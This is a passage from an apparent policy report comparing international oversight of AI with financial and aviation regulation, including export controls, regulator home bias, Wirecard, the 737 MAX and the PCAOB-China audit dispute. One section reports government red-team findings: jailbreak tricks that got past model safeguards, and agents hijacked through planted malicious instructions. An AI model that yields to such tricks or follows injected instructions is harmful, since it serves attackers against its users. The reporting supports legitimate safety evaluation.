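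The Treasury dropped the beneficial ownership reporting requirement for American companies and American owners in March 2025. By then, companies formed in the United States had filed about 15 million reports (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). On 11 August 2026, the Treasury made the exemption permanent and promised to delete what Americans had reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). It did so while the United States was itself under review, between the assessors' visit and the plenary's verdict.

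Assessors rated American transparency about who owns companies Low, the same as in 2016. Pycraft quotes their estimate that 11,667 foreign companies a year would now have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. Yet on 6 November, before FATF published the report, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The Treasury could honestly say this because the United States had strong ratings on most other measures.

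FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up but not on the grey list. Before the verdict, *Money Laundering Bulletin* had asked in *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* whether FATF would ever list the country. One innocent explanation is that FATF usually lists countries that do badly across many measures, and the United States did badly on only two.

But grey-listing the United States might fail even if its ratings justified it. A bank in Frankfurt loses little by closing an account for a bank in a small grey-listed country, but it cannot easily give up its dollar account in New York, because its customers borrow, trade and save in dollars. American officials know that foreign banks would have to hurt themselves badly to punish the United States.

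American courts may now do more than FATF to restore the reporting rules. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, arguing that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). FATF cannot compel the Treasury, but its criticism could help domestic opponents of the exemption.

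### Why nobody punished the delays to Basel III

The Basel Committee has no equivalent of the grey list. In 2014 its reviewers gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", but European banks kept their access to other markets.

The final part of Basel III, the Committee's latest major standard, has tested its influence again. The Committee agreed it in December 2017, mainly to limit how far banks can cut their required capital by using their own models of risk. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give $50 billion, the bank would eventually have to use at least $72.5 billion. The Committee set a deadline of January 2022, then moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

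China's new capital rules took effect in January 2024. The EU applied most of the standard in January 2025 but has twice postponed the part on banks' trading, which it now plans to apply from January 2027. Britain plans to apply most of its rules from January 2027 and those for some of the models that banks use for trading a year later.

The United States was further behind. Its regulators proposed rules in July 2023, and the banks campaigned hard against them. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, offered to reduce the planned increase in the largest banks' capital from about 19 per cent to 9 per cent. The United States still had no final rule at the start of 2026, when Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, was working on a milder version.

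British regulators delayed their own rules, saying they wanted to see what the United States would do, and the European Commission gave a similar reason for postponing the trading rules. Both feared that their banks would lose business if they moved first. The 1988 Accord was supposed to solve this problem, but the United States, the largest financial power, had demanded the standard in 1987 and was now holding back, and nobody threatened to shut its banks out of London or Frankfurt.

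Shared fear of a crisis has kept all these governments in the Basel Committee, and most have adopted much of what it agreed. But that fear has not made them accept a costly rule on time when a major competitor does not. If the same is true of AI, American and Chinese agencies might keep meeting for years while each waits for the other to impose expensive safeguards.

### What an AI network could withhold

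Exclusion works only if the target loses more from being shut out than from complying, and expects compliance to restore its access. Those who shut it out must also be able to bear their own losses. These conditions explain why the grey list has had more influence on small economies than on the United States, and they can be applied to AI.

The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose could influence a state with a small AI industry and large exports. They are much less likely to influence the United States, because other countries rely on office software, phones and cloud services that contain American AI. Countries that banned these products would have to replace much of their software. China could expect some of its customers to refuse to ban its products for similar reasons.

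A ban on one dangerous model would cost less than a ban on everything a country makes. The EU can already order an American or Chinese company to withdraw a model from its market. This is the closest present counterpart to the position of New York and London in 1987, since one large market can demand the same conditions from both rivals. But the developer could keep using the model at home, and neither government would have to reveal anything about models not offered to Europeans. If the American laboratory's troublesome model never left the United States, the EU would have no market access to withhold.

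Threatening to cut off access to models seems to give the two rivals even less leverage over each other. American developers already keep most of their services out of China. OpenAI blocked access from there in 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban in 2025 to companies with majority Chinese ownership. China allows the public to use only generative AI services that have passed its own controls. Each side therefore already withholds much of the access it could threaten to withdraw. Many leading Chinese models are also free to download, and a developer cannot recall a copy that someone already has.

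The United States prepared a legal control on exporting model weights but never enforced it. The Commerce Department removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington could write a new control, but it would matter only if the United States first allowed Chinese companies access that they valued and could later lose.

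A network might also stop sharing its warnings with a member, much as FATF suspended Russia from its meetings. This would hurt a government that had come to rely on the warnings. But the threat is least credible for the most important warnings, because withholding them could also harm the other members. If they stop warning China about a dangerous training method, a Chinese developer may use it and cause an accident that affects them too.

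### The chip rule of November 2026

Advanced chips are the strongest source of leverage, since developers cannot train a leading model without them and American companies design most of the best ones. Chinese companies partly got around American restrictions on chip sales by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

The Commerce Department tried to close that route with a rule it issued on 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left to meet President Xi, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries and territories. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers, according to National Law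 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already serving them had 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold for "a large amount" equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach a training limit of 10²⁶ operations. A rule meant only to stop dangerous training runs could have set the threshold much higher. This rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a careful Chinese developer needs the same licence as a reckless one.

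For other countries, the rule works more like a FATF list. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers might pass them on, but makes an exception for American companies. About 40 countries already faced such requirements, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

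Malaysia shows how a middle-sized country may respond. In the same month, its trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. An inspectorate would want this information. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether American pressure produced the announcement, but the announcement fits Morse's findings about countries that depend on outside markets. The United States could probably use access to chips to make many countries adopt AI safety rules, as long as its own companies did not risk losing supplies.

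### Whether a control used against a rival can also reward it

A licence can carry conditions, so chip controls could in principle reward good behaviour. The United States moved in this direction in January 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began reviewing applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

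In return, the department set conditions, which it published in the Federal Register. Sales of a product to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, American customers had to come first, and buyers had to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Under existing law, a future licence could also require the buyer to test its models for break-ins and let someone check the results.

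Whether China would accept the safety condition depends on how much compliance would increase its access to the chips. Suppose full access is worth 10 points to China and it loses 3 by meeting the condition. If Washington approves 20 per cent of licences whatever China does, China loses 3 points by complying and gains nothing. If Washington approves 70 per cent for companies that comply and 20 per cent for the rest, compliance gains China 5 points in access, which leaves it 2 points better off after the loss of 3.

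But each approval would also help a rival. If full access for China would cut the United States' lead by 4 points, the extra approvals would cut it by 2, and Washington will offer them only if it values the safety condition more than those 2 points. FATF's members give up no such advantage when they take Bulgaria off the grey list. The main difference between financial exclusion and chip controls is that banks want an excluded country back once it has reformed, whereas a government trying to stay ahead of a rival may prefer to keep it out.

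Morrison Foerster describes US export controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. Chinese officials who believe this will doubt that passing any safety test could earn them the best chips. They may also suspect that the United States would use a new safety condition to learn what Chinese developers can do. To overcome these doubts, the United States would have to promise specific chips in return for specific steps, and keep the promise even as those chips helped Chinese companies catch up.

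The two governments have managed a limited exchange of this kind. In late 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies controlled by blacklisted firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This was part of a trade truce under which China suspended controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic devices. Controls adopted against a rival can therefore still be exchanged for concessions. The concession here was on trade, where each government could quickly see whether the other had kept its word.

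The truce also shows that China can make its own threats of exclusion. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. American industry needs these minerals to make chips and other electronics. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, but the two presidents met days later and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI.

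Of the measures considered here, only threats to withhold chips and minerals could put heavy pressure on both countries at once. Each government could promise to keep supplying the other as long as the other honoured an agreement on AI, so no third country would be needed to punish violations. But both already use these threats to protect their trade truce, which comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. If China is already withholding minerals because of a chip rule, it cannot withhold them again when it discovers a concealed AI accident. A safety agreement would need supplies that both governments had agreed to keep out of their other disputes, and neither has yet offered any.

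## How far national regulators favour their own firms

A threat to cut off chips or minerals cannot deter a breach that nobody reports, so it matters whether national agencies would shield their own developers, as the sceptics predict. The best evidence on how regulators behave comes from banking, where researchers have twice compared regulators with different loyalties under the same rules.

### Two examiners at the same bank

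Many American banks hold a charter from a state instead of the federal government. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to spare the banks two examinations in one year, but the rotation is also close to an experiment. Because the schedule determines who examines a bank next, neither side should consistently find the banks in worse health than the other.

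*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses the Federal Reserve's records of these examinations from 1996 to 2010. After each visit, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme trouble). A bad rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from opening branches or merging. The table shows which side made the changes.

| Change in a bank's rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
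|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Downgrades at banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks shared with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 60% | 40% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners. That is less than the "almost twice" in the paper's abstract, although the ratio was nearly three to one at banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. State examiners reversed some federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points after its first federal examination and improved by 0.05 points at the state examination that followed.

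The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. An AI agency would have to make many similar judgements, such as whether a company's safety staff could really stop a release.

Leniency seems to have done harm. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks were unable to repay government rescue money after the 2008 crisis. A bank was also more likely to end up in severe trouble if federal examiners had been much harsher on it than state examiners, and a gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of such trouble. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble. They also point out that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, because an economy needs some risk-taking.

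Of three explanations tested for the gap between state and federal ratings, concern for the local economy had the most support. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, its examiners became about 50 per cent more lenient relative to federal ones. State examiners have more reason than federal ones to worry about the jobs and credit their state loses when a bank fails. Lack of skill also mattered, since states that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones.

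The researchers found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency. Fewer examiners left for private finance in the most lenient states, whereas more should have left if they were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The researchers take this as a sign that those states had weaker staff.

On average, the bias was small, a swing of about 0.06 points, or 1.5 per cent of the distance from 1 to 5. In the earlier cheap-talk example, an agency with a gap of that size, 0.015, could credibly report six different grades, compared with two when the gap was 0.2. The comparison is very rough, because only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, so the examiners were really using a shorter scale. But it suggests that ordinary local loyalty would still leave a network with plenty of useful reports. However, the bias grew when the stakes rose, and an agency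 in an AI race may face every year the kind of pressure that a state examiner faces in a recession.

Before the rotation in the study began, federal and state examiners both covered the same bank in every period. Once they started taking turns, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks outside the scheme. A strict outside examiner evidently has more influence when present every time than when alternating with a lenient colleague.

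### When the European Central Bank took over

In November 2014, euro-area governments moved supervision of their largest banks from national authorities to the European Central Bank (ECB). These banks, about 130 in all, held roughly 85 per cent of the area's banking assets. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors under the same rules. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied the change at 43 German banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, 29 of which moved to the ECB.

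The German central bank keeps a register of how risky each bank considers each of its borrowers. Many companies borrow from several banks, so a company may have one loan from a bank whose supervision moved to the ECB and another from a bank whose supervision did not. If the company gets into difficulty, both banks should raise their estimates of the risk. If only the bank under the ECB does so, the change of supervisor is the likely reason.

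After the move, the banks under the ECB raised their risk weights for the same borrower by about 7 percentage points relative to the other banks. Under the Basel minimum of 8 per cent, raising the risk weight on €100 million of loans from 50 to 57 per cent increases the capital a bank needs from €4 million to €4.56 million. Losses on the loans did not change in the same way, so the ECB was apparently requiring more capital for the same risk.

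Before supervision moved to the European Central Bank (ECB), national supervisors were more lenient with large banks. Large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though the large banks lost more on the loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB.

Banks with heavy losses had received no such favour. Haselmann and colleagues therefore think that the supervisors were acting from self-interest, because large banks have more jobs to offer them and more money for lobbying, rather than from concern for the local economy. The results fit equally well with a government going easy on its biggest banks to help them win business abroad. Agarwal and colleagues also found more leniency towards larger banks, but could not say which of their three explanations was responsible.

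The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes national officials but has a leader from another country. The ECB was short of staff at first, so national officials filled most of the places on the teams for its smaller banks. When Haselmann and colleagues left those banks out, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. Banks with more outsiders on their teams seem to have faced stricter supervision, so governments could reduce the bias without excluding the national agency altogether.

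The ECB made banks more cautious, but it was further from them and seems to have known less about them. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well each group of banks' models separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the largest ECB-supervised banks, while it rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at banks under national supervisors.

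Banks supervised by the ECB also cut their lending to the same company by about 10 per cent relative to banks that still had a national supervisor, and riskier borrowers turned to the nationally supervised banks. An AI inspectorate that covered only the largest developers could likewise push dangerous work towards smaller ones.

### Wirecard and its critics

The supervisors in both studies were lenient, but they did not act against people who reported bad news. BaFin, the financial regulator and one of the German authorities in the second study, came close to doing so in the Wirecard case.

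Wirecard was a payments company that joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares, in September 2018. The Financial Times had questioned its accounts since 2015. On 30 January 2019 the newspaper reported suspicions that a senior Wirecard executive in Singapore had used forged contracts. Two days later BaFin opened an investigation into whether somebody was manipulating the market against Wirecard.

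BaFin was worried about short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. This gives them a motive to spread bad news about a company, whether or not it is true. On 18 February BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, citing "short attacks" on the company in 2008 and 2016 and the latest negative press reports. On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists.

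Fraser Perring, a short seller who had co-written a critical report on Wirecard, said he sent his findings to BaFin in February 2016. He heard nothing until 2018, when he discovered he was under criminal investigation, according to Focus Malaysia's *Germany’s long, lonely campaign*. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Three days before the ban, BaFin responded to the accusations by asking the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), the body that made the first check of German companies' accounts, to examine Wirecard's latest half-year figures. FREP had not finished when Wirecard said on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency three days later. In September, prosecutors dropped their case against the journalists for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *German prosecutors drop probe into FT over Wirecard* (2020). The prosecutors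 had found the reporting "fundamentally accurate", according to AP's *German prosecutors drop probe of journalists over Wirecard* (2020).

On the day of the insolvency filing, the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency governed by the heads of the national regulators, to investigate. ESMA's own staff and experts from national authorities carried out a peer review in a little over four months. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that BaFin and FREP had enough staff and that they were highly skilled.

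ESMA's reviewers were more worried about BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the German finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. This gave the ministry a chance to interfere, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that it had. Some of the BaFin staff who looked for market abuse traded in Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know which shares its employees held. Secrecy rules sometimes prevented BaFin and FREP from exchanging information efficiently, although both were German bodies working on the same company.

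But the peer review covered only the supervision of company accounts, so it did not judge the ban on short selling or the complaint against the journalists. Sven Giegold, then a Green member of the European Parliament, objected in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* (2020) that such reviews have a narrow framework. ESMA would also have been poorly placed to judge the ban, because it had approved it. BaFin notified ESMA of its plan on 17 February 2019, and BaFin's announcement the next day, *Wirecard AG* (2019), cited ESMA's positive opinion. With only a day to decide, the other national regulators in ESMA probably had little information besides BaFin's own account.

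*The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) argues that home-country bias led BaFin to defend Wirecard against accusations from abroad instead of checking them. After their inquiry, opposition members of the German parliament similarly blamed a "siege mentality" towards foreigners and a longing for a digital national champion (BloombergQuint, *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal*). They also had a political motive, since the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was then running for chancellor.

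Nothing public shows that BaFin knew of the fraud at Wirecard and hid it. Its officials seem to have believed the company. This kind of bias would be especially hard for a network to deal with, because an agency that trusts its national champion will reassure its peers in good faith, and their skill at spotting lies will not help. The fraud was exposed when the banks that supposedly held the missing money told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that the documents confirming it were forged. An inspector with the right to call those banks could have found this out much earlier.

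### When other countries stopped trusting the FAA

Aviation regulators rely heavily on the authority in the country where a manufacturer designs its aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and other countries largely accepted its judgement. The aircraft's new software could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. The software contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

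China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, the day the FAA said it still had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on 13 March, a few hours before the United States. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis instead of to the United States.

The loss of trust lasted much longer than those three days. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The EU waited until January 2021, after its own review and test flights. China accepted Boeing's changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States throughout, so safety may not have been its only reason for waiting. A government can exaggerate doubts about a rival's product, just as a home regulator can play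 down doubts about a product made in its own country.

The case also shows why it is important to distinguish a company's delay in reporting a fault from a regulator's failure to warn others about it. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It told the FAA about 13 months later, after the Lion Air crash, so the FAA could not have warned anyone in the meantime.

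In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later. This does not prove that the FAA wanted to protect Boeing. The agency had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, and may have believed that this was enough for the time being.

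The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to help review how it had approved the aircraft. Their October 2019 report concluded that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. Boeing employees had done much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, and in January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency. The FAA's worst failure was therefore its ignorance, which resulted partly from leaving so much of the work to Boeing.

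The United States let a Chinese regulator examine how it had approved an American aircraft when China had leverage. Chinese airlines already had the aircraft in their fleets, and Boeing could not deliver more to China until the regulator was satisfied. China would have no such leverage with an unreleased AI model, and the United States would have more secrets left to lose.

The same dates matter when an AI system causes harm abroad. An outsider needs to know when the developer discovered the problem, when it told its own government and when that government told the country affected. If the developer waits a month before telling its government, the developer is responsible for that month's delay. If nobody publishes the date on which the government found out, a late warning is not evidence that the government shielded the developer.

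### What the AI agencies publish

CAISI, the American testing centre, has an openly national task. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to evaluate the AI systems of US adversaries. The officials best placed to warn Beijing about an American model therefore also have to protect American companies from foreign regulators. Congress saw a similar conflict at the FAA, which had to both promote aviation and keep it safe, and in 1996 it removed the duty to promote. This conflict gives CAISI a reason to shield developers, but we have to look at what it publishes to see whether it does.

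In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

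A regulator can favour its own firms with accurate results if it mostly tests for things their rivals do badly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published figures on DeepSeek's models that were politically convenient but not necessarily wrong, and a Chinese laboratory could check them because the models can be downloaded. CAISI had more freedom in choosing what to test. For example, the White House had called for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat their government's narratives in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models did this.

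The American agency has also published unfavourable results about an American model. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart reported on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most of the American tests, publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards.

After the name change, developers often supplied the details themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could use them to take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Security researchers normally keep a flaw quiet until the company has fixed it, so CAISI's initial silence was good practice.

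CAISI looked harsher on DeepSeek in public than on American developers, but it could test DeepSeek's models without permission, whereas it needs American companies' cooperation to see their unreleased ones. To show that CAISI was shielding a developer, a critic would need evidence that it withheld an unwelcome result for the developer's sake. Such evidence would be hard to find even if the practice were common.

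Outsiders have even less to examine in China. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies must test generative AI services with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. The companies submit their assessments to the Cyberspace Administration, which publishes the names of services that complete the process but not their scores. Foreigners therefore cannot tell whether the regulator has been lenient with a favoured company. There is no public equivalent of the ratings of American banks or the German loan register.

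Chinese researchers publish some comparisons of Chinese and American models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported testing models from both countries for dangerous abilities, using the same thresholds for each. But the laboratory does not regulate the companies, and we can learn little from a research report about how the Cyberspace Administration responds to a bad result.

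Chinese law is clearer about who may be told of software flaws. Since September 2021, it has barred anyone who finds an unpublished flaw from giving the details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on millions of computers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

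The ministry wanted to learn of the flaw early. It was not shielding a domestic firm, since the flaw was not in a Chinese product. The rules also limit who else can learn of such flaws early. If a Chinese model found a similar flaw during a test, its developer could warn the software's maker but could not send CAISI the details.

### Capture, lack of skill or national interest

The remedy depends on why regulators favour their own firms. If they are too close to the companies, a more distant supervisor should help, as the ECB apparently did in Germany. If they lack skill, governments can spend more on training. Among American states, such spending was associated with a smaller gap. Neither remedy stops a government from wanting its own AI developer to win.

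ESMA's peer review of the Wirecard case praised BaFin's staff, which counts against lack of skill as an explanation, but it also found that information was poorly shared inside BaFin. The accounting team missed relevant newspaper articles, even some that had sent Wirecard's share price down sharply. Poor organisation explains why BaFin was slow to notice the fraud but not why it pursued the journalists, for which national loyalty is a better explanation.

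Like the FAA in 2017, AI agencies depend on industry for access and technical knowledge, and they recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers do. A foreign government will therefore sometimes think an agency is shielding a company when the agency doesn't know about the problem. If an American company never shows CAISI a finding, CAISI cannot pass it on, and Chinese officials may wrongly conclude that the agency is hiding something.

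Nobody has measured how much AI agencies favour their own developers. The banking studies suggest a modest bias in normal times and a larger one when more is at stake. But American states and the federal government are not strategic rivals, nor were Germany and the ECB, so the bias between the United States and China is probably larger.

American and Chinese testers could begin to measure this bias by borrowing the design of the American bank study. Each side would run the same tests on the same downloadable models, half of them American and half Chinese, and publish its scores before seeing the other's. If each side consistently gave its own country's models better scores than the other side did, the difference would be a rough measure of the bias. The estimate would probably be low, because testers have a good reason to be honest when they know a rival can repeat their work.

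## The dispute over audit inspections in China

Two rival states can check each other's results on a model that anyone can download, but checking a company's private files is harder. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities cited secrecy in refusing to let American inspectors read the files of Chinese auditors. They gave way in 2022. This dispute is the closest case in finance to the problem of overseeing AI, because the two governments were strategic rivals and one was withholding information about its own firms.

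### Why American inspectors wanted the files

A company that sells shares in New York must publish its accounts, and an independent auditor must check them. The auditor keeps working papers, which record what it tested and what evidence it found. After accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of an auditor's past audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts, but they do not audit the company again.

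The law also covers auditors outside the United States, because a company could otherwise escape inspection by hiring a firm abroad. The PCAOB now inspects auditors in more than 50 countries and territories, and most governments agreed to terms without much trouble.

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited American regulators' access to audit papers, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese law also required companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country. Compliance Week reported that auditors could go to prison for giving papers to a foreign regulator, but could lose the right to audit companies listed in the United States if they refused. Testimony to a congressional commission, published by USCC (2013), called this a conflict of law.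 The Americans had to request papers from the CSRC, which therefore had the role a national AI agency would have in a regulator network.

Some of the listed companies were large state-owned firms in sensitive industries, and their auditors' papers could contain real secrets. But secrecy also helped companies that were cheating. Accounting scandals at Chinese companies had cost American investors billions of dollars by 2013, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China deal on audit inspections runs into snags*. Without the papers, the PCAOB could not tell whether a refusal was meant to protect real secrets or hide cheating.

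### Cooperation without a penalty

In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's finance ministry that let each side request audit documents from the other for its investigations (PCAOB 2013). The memorandum did not allow routine inspections, so the PCAOB could ask only about audits it already had some reason to suspect. Either side could also refuse a request that conflicted with its laws, public policy or essential national interest, according to Mondaq's *Incremental Progress*.

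The memorandum seemed to help at first, and Chinese authorities released documents for a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB and American stock markets. The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, hoped to agree on inspections within months. But a pilot inspection began only in 2016 and soon stalled because the PCAOB thought the Chinese side was allowing too little access. In a note later added to its 2013 announcement, the PCAOB said that Chinese cooperation had "not been sufficient" to obtain documents and testimony in time.

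The dispute counts against the hope that officials who do the same job will cooperate once they get to know each other. The agencies had a signed agreement and years of meetings, but most of the burden of honouring the agreement fell on the Chinese side. American companies hardly ever list their shares in mainland China, so the CSRC had little need for American audit papers. The PCAOB therefore could not retaliate by withholding something the CSRC wanted.

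### The delisting clock

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, added the missing penalty for blocked inspections. Each year the PCAOB would decide whether a foreign government was obstructing its inspections. The SEC would then identify the companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, and it would have to ban trading in the shares of any company identified three years in a row.

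The PCAOB (2021) made its first finding of obstruction that December, covering all its registered auditors based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of them had signed audit reports for 191 listed companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. Chinese authorities had said that they could give access only under a cooperation agreement, but the PCAOB found that they repeatedly took positions that prevented the two sides from completing or carrying out such an agreement.

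The first bans were due in 2024. While the two sides negotiated, the Senate passed a bill to bring them forward by a year, and Congress enacted that change at the end of 2022.

Beijing had good reason to believe the threat. The Act gave the SEC no discretion once the three years were up, so Chinese diplomats could not persuade it to make an exception. The United States also had relatively little to lose by carrying out the threat. In September 2022, the Congressional Research Service estimated that the Chinese companies at risk made up about 2.5 per cent of the value of the American stock market. For China, the move would hurt some of its largest companies, including Alibaba, and shut them out of a market 2.6 times the size of those in mainland China and Hong Kong combined.

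In April 2022 the CSRC proposed to drop a rule that Chinese regulators must lead any inspection in China. That month it also began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three investigations. On 26 August the two sides signed a new agreement, the Statement of Protocol. The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had probably prompted the agreement. The timing supports this view, since nearly 20 years of American requests had achieved little and the agreement came 20 months after the Act.

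### One protocol, two accounts of it

The governments did not publish the protocol, reportedly at China's request, but each described it separately. The American description comes from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), and the Congressional Research Service compared the two governments' statements.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing auditors and files | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting China | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
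| Documents | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over, subject to Chinese data laws |
| Interviews | Inspectors question anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese regulators take part in the interviews |

The accounts differ in emphasis, but both could be accurate, because an official can sit in on every interview without stopping the witness from answering. The protocol also had a special procedure for a small set of sensitive information, such as personal data. Inspectors could read this information in full but could not freely take it away.

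The inspections therefore depended largely on how the Chinese authorities behaved. The law firm Hogan Lovells advised auditors in mainland China not to respond directly to American regulators without involving the Chinese authorities. Chinese officials would have had many opportunities to slow an inspection.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), they deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies.

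The PCAOB's inspectors began with five audits. They later added one at each firm in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and another after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. These late additions made the test harder to cheat, because nobody could have cleaned up those papers over the summer. The inspectors also asked for documents to take away midway through their visit and at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The CSRC arranged for witnesses to appear when the PCAOB wanted them.

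On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB's board decided that it had complete access and withdrew its findings of obstruction, which ended the countdown to a US trading ban for about 200 companies. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, was careful to say that China had complied "at least in 2022", according to CCH.

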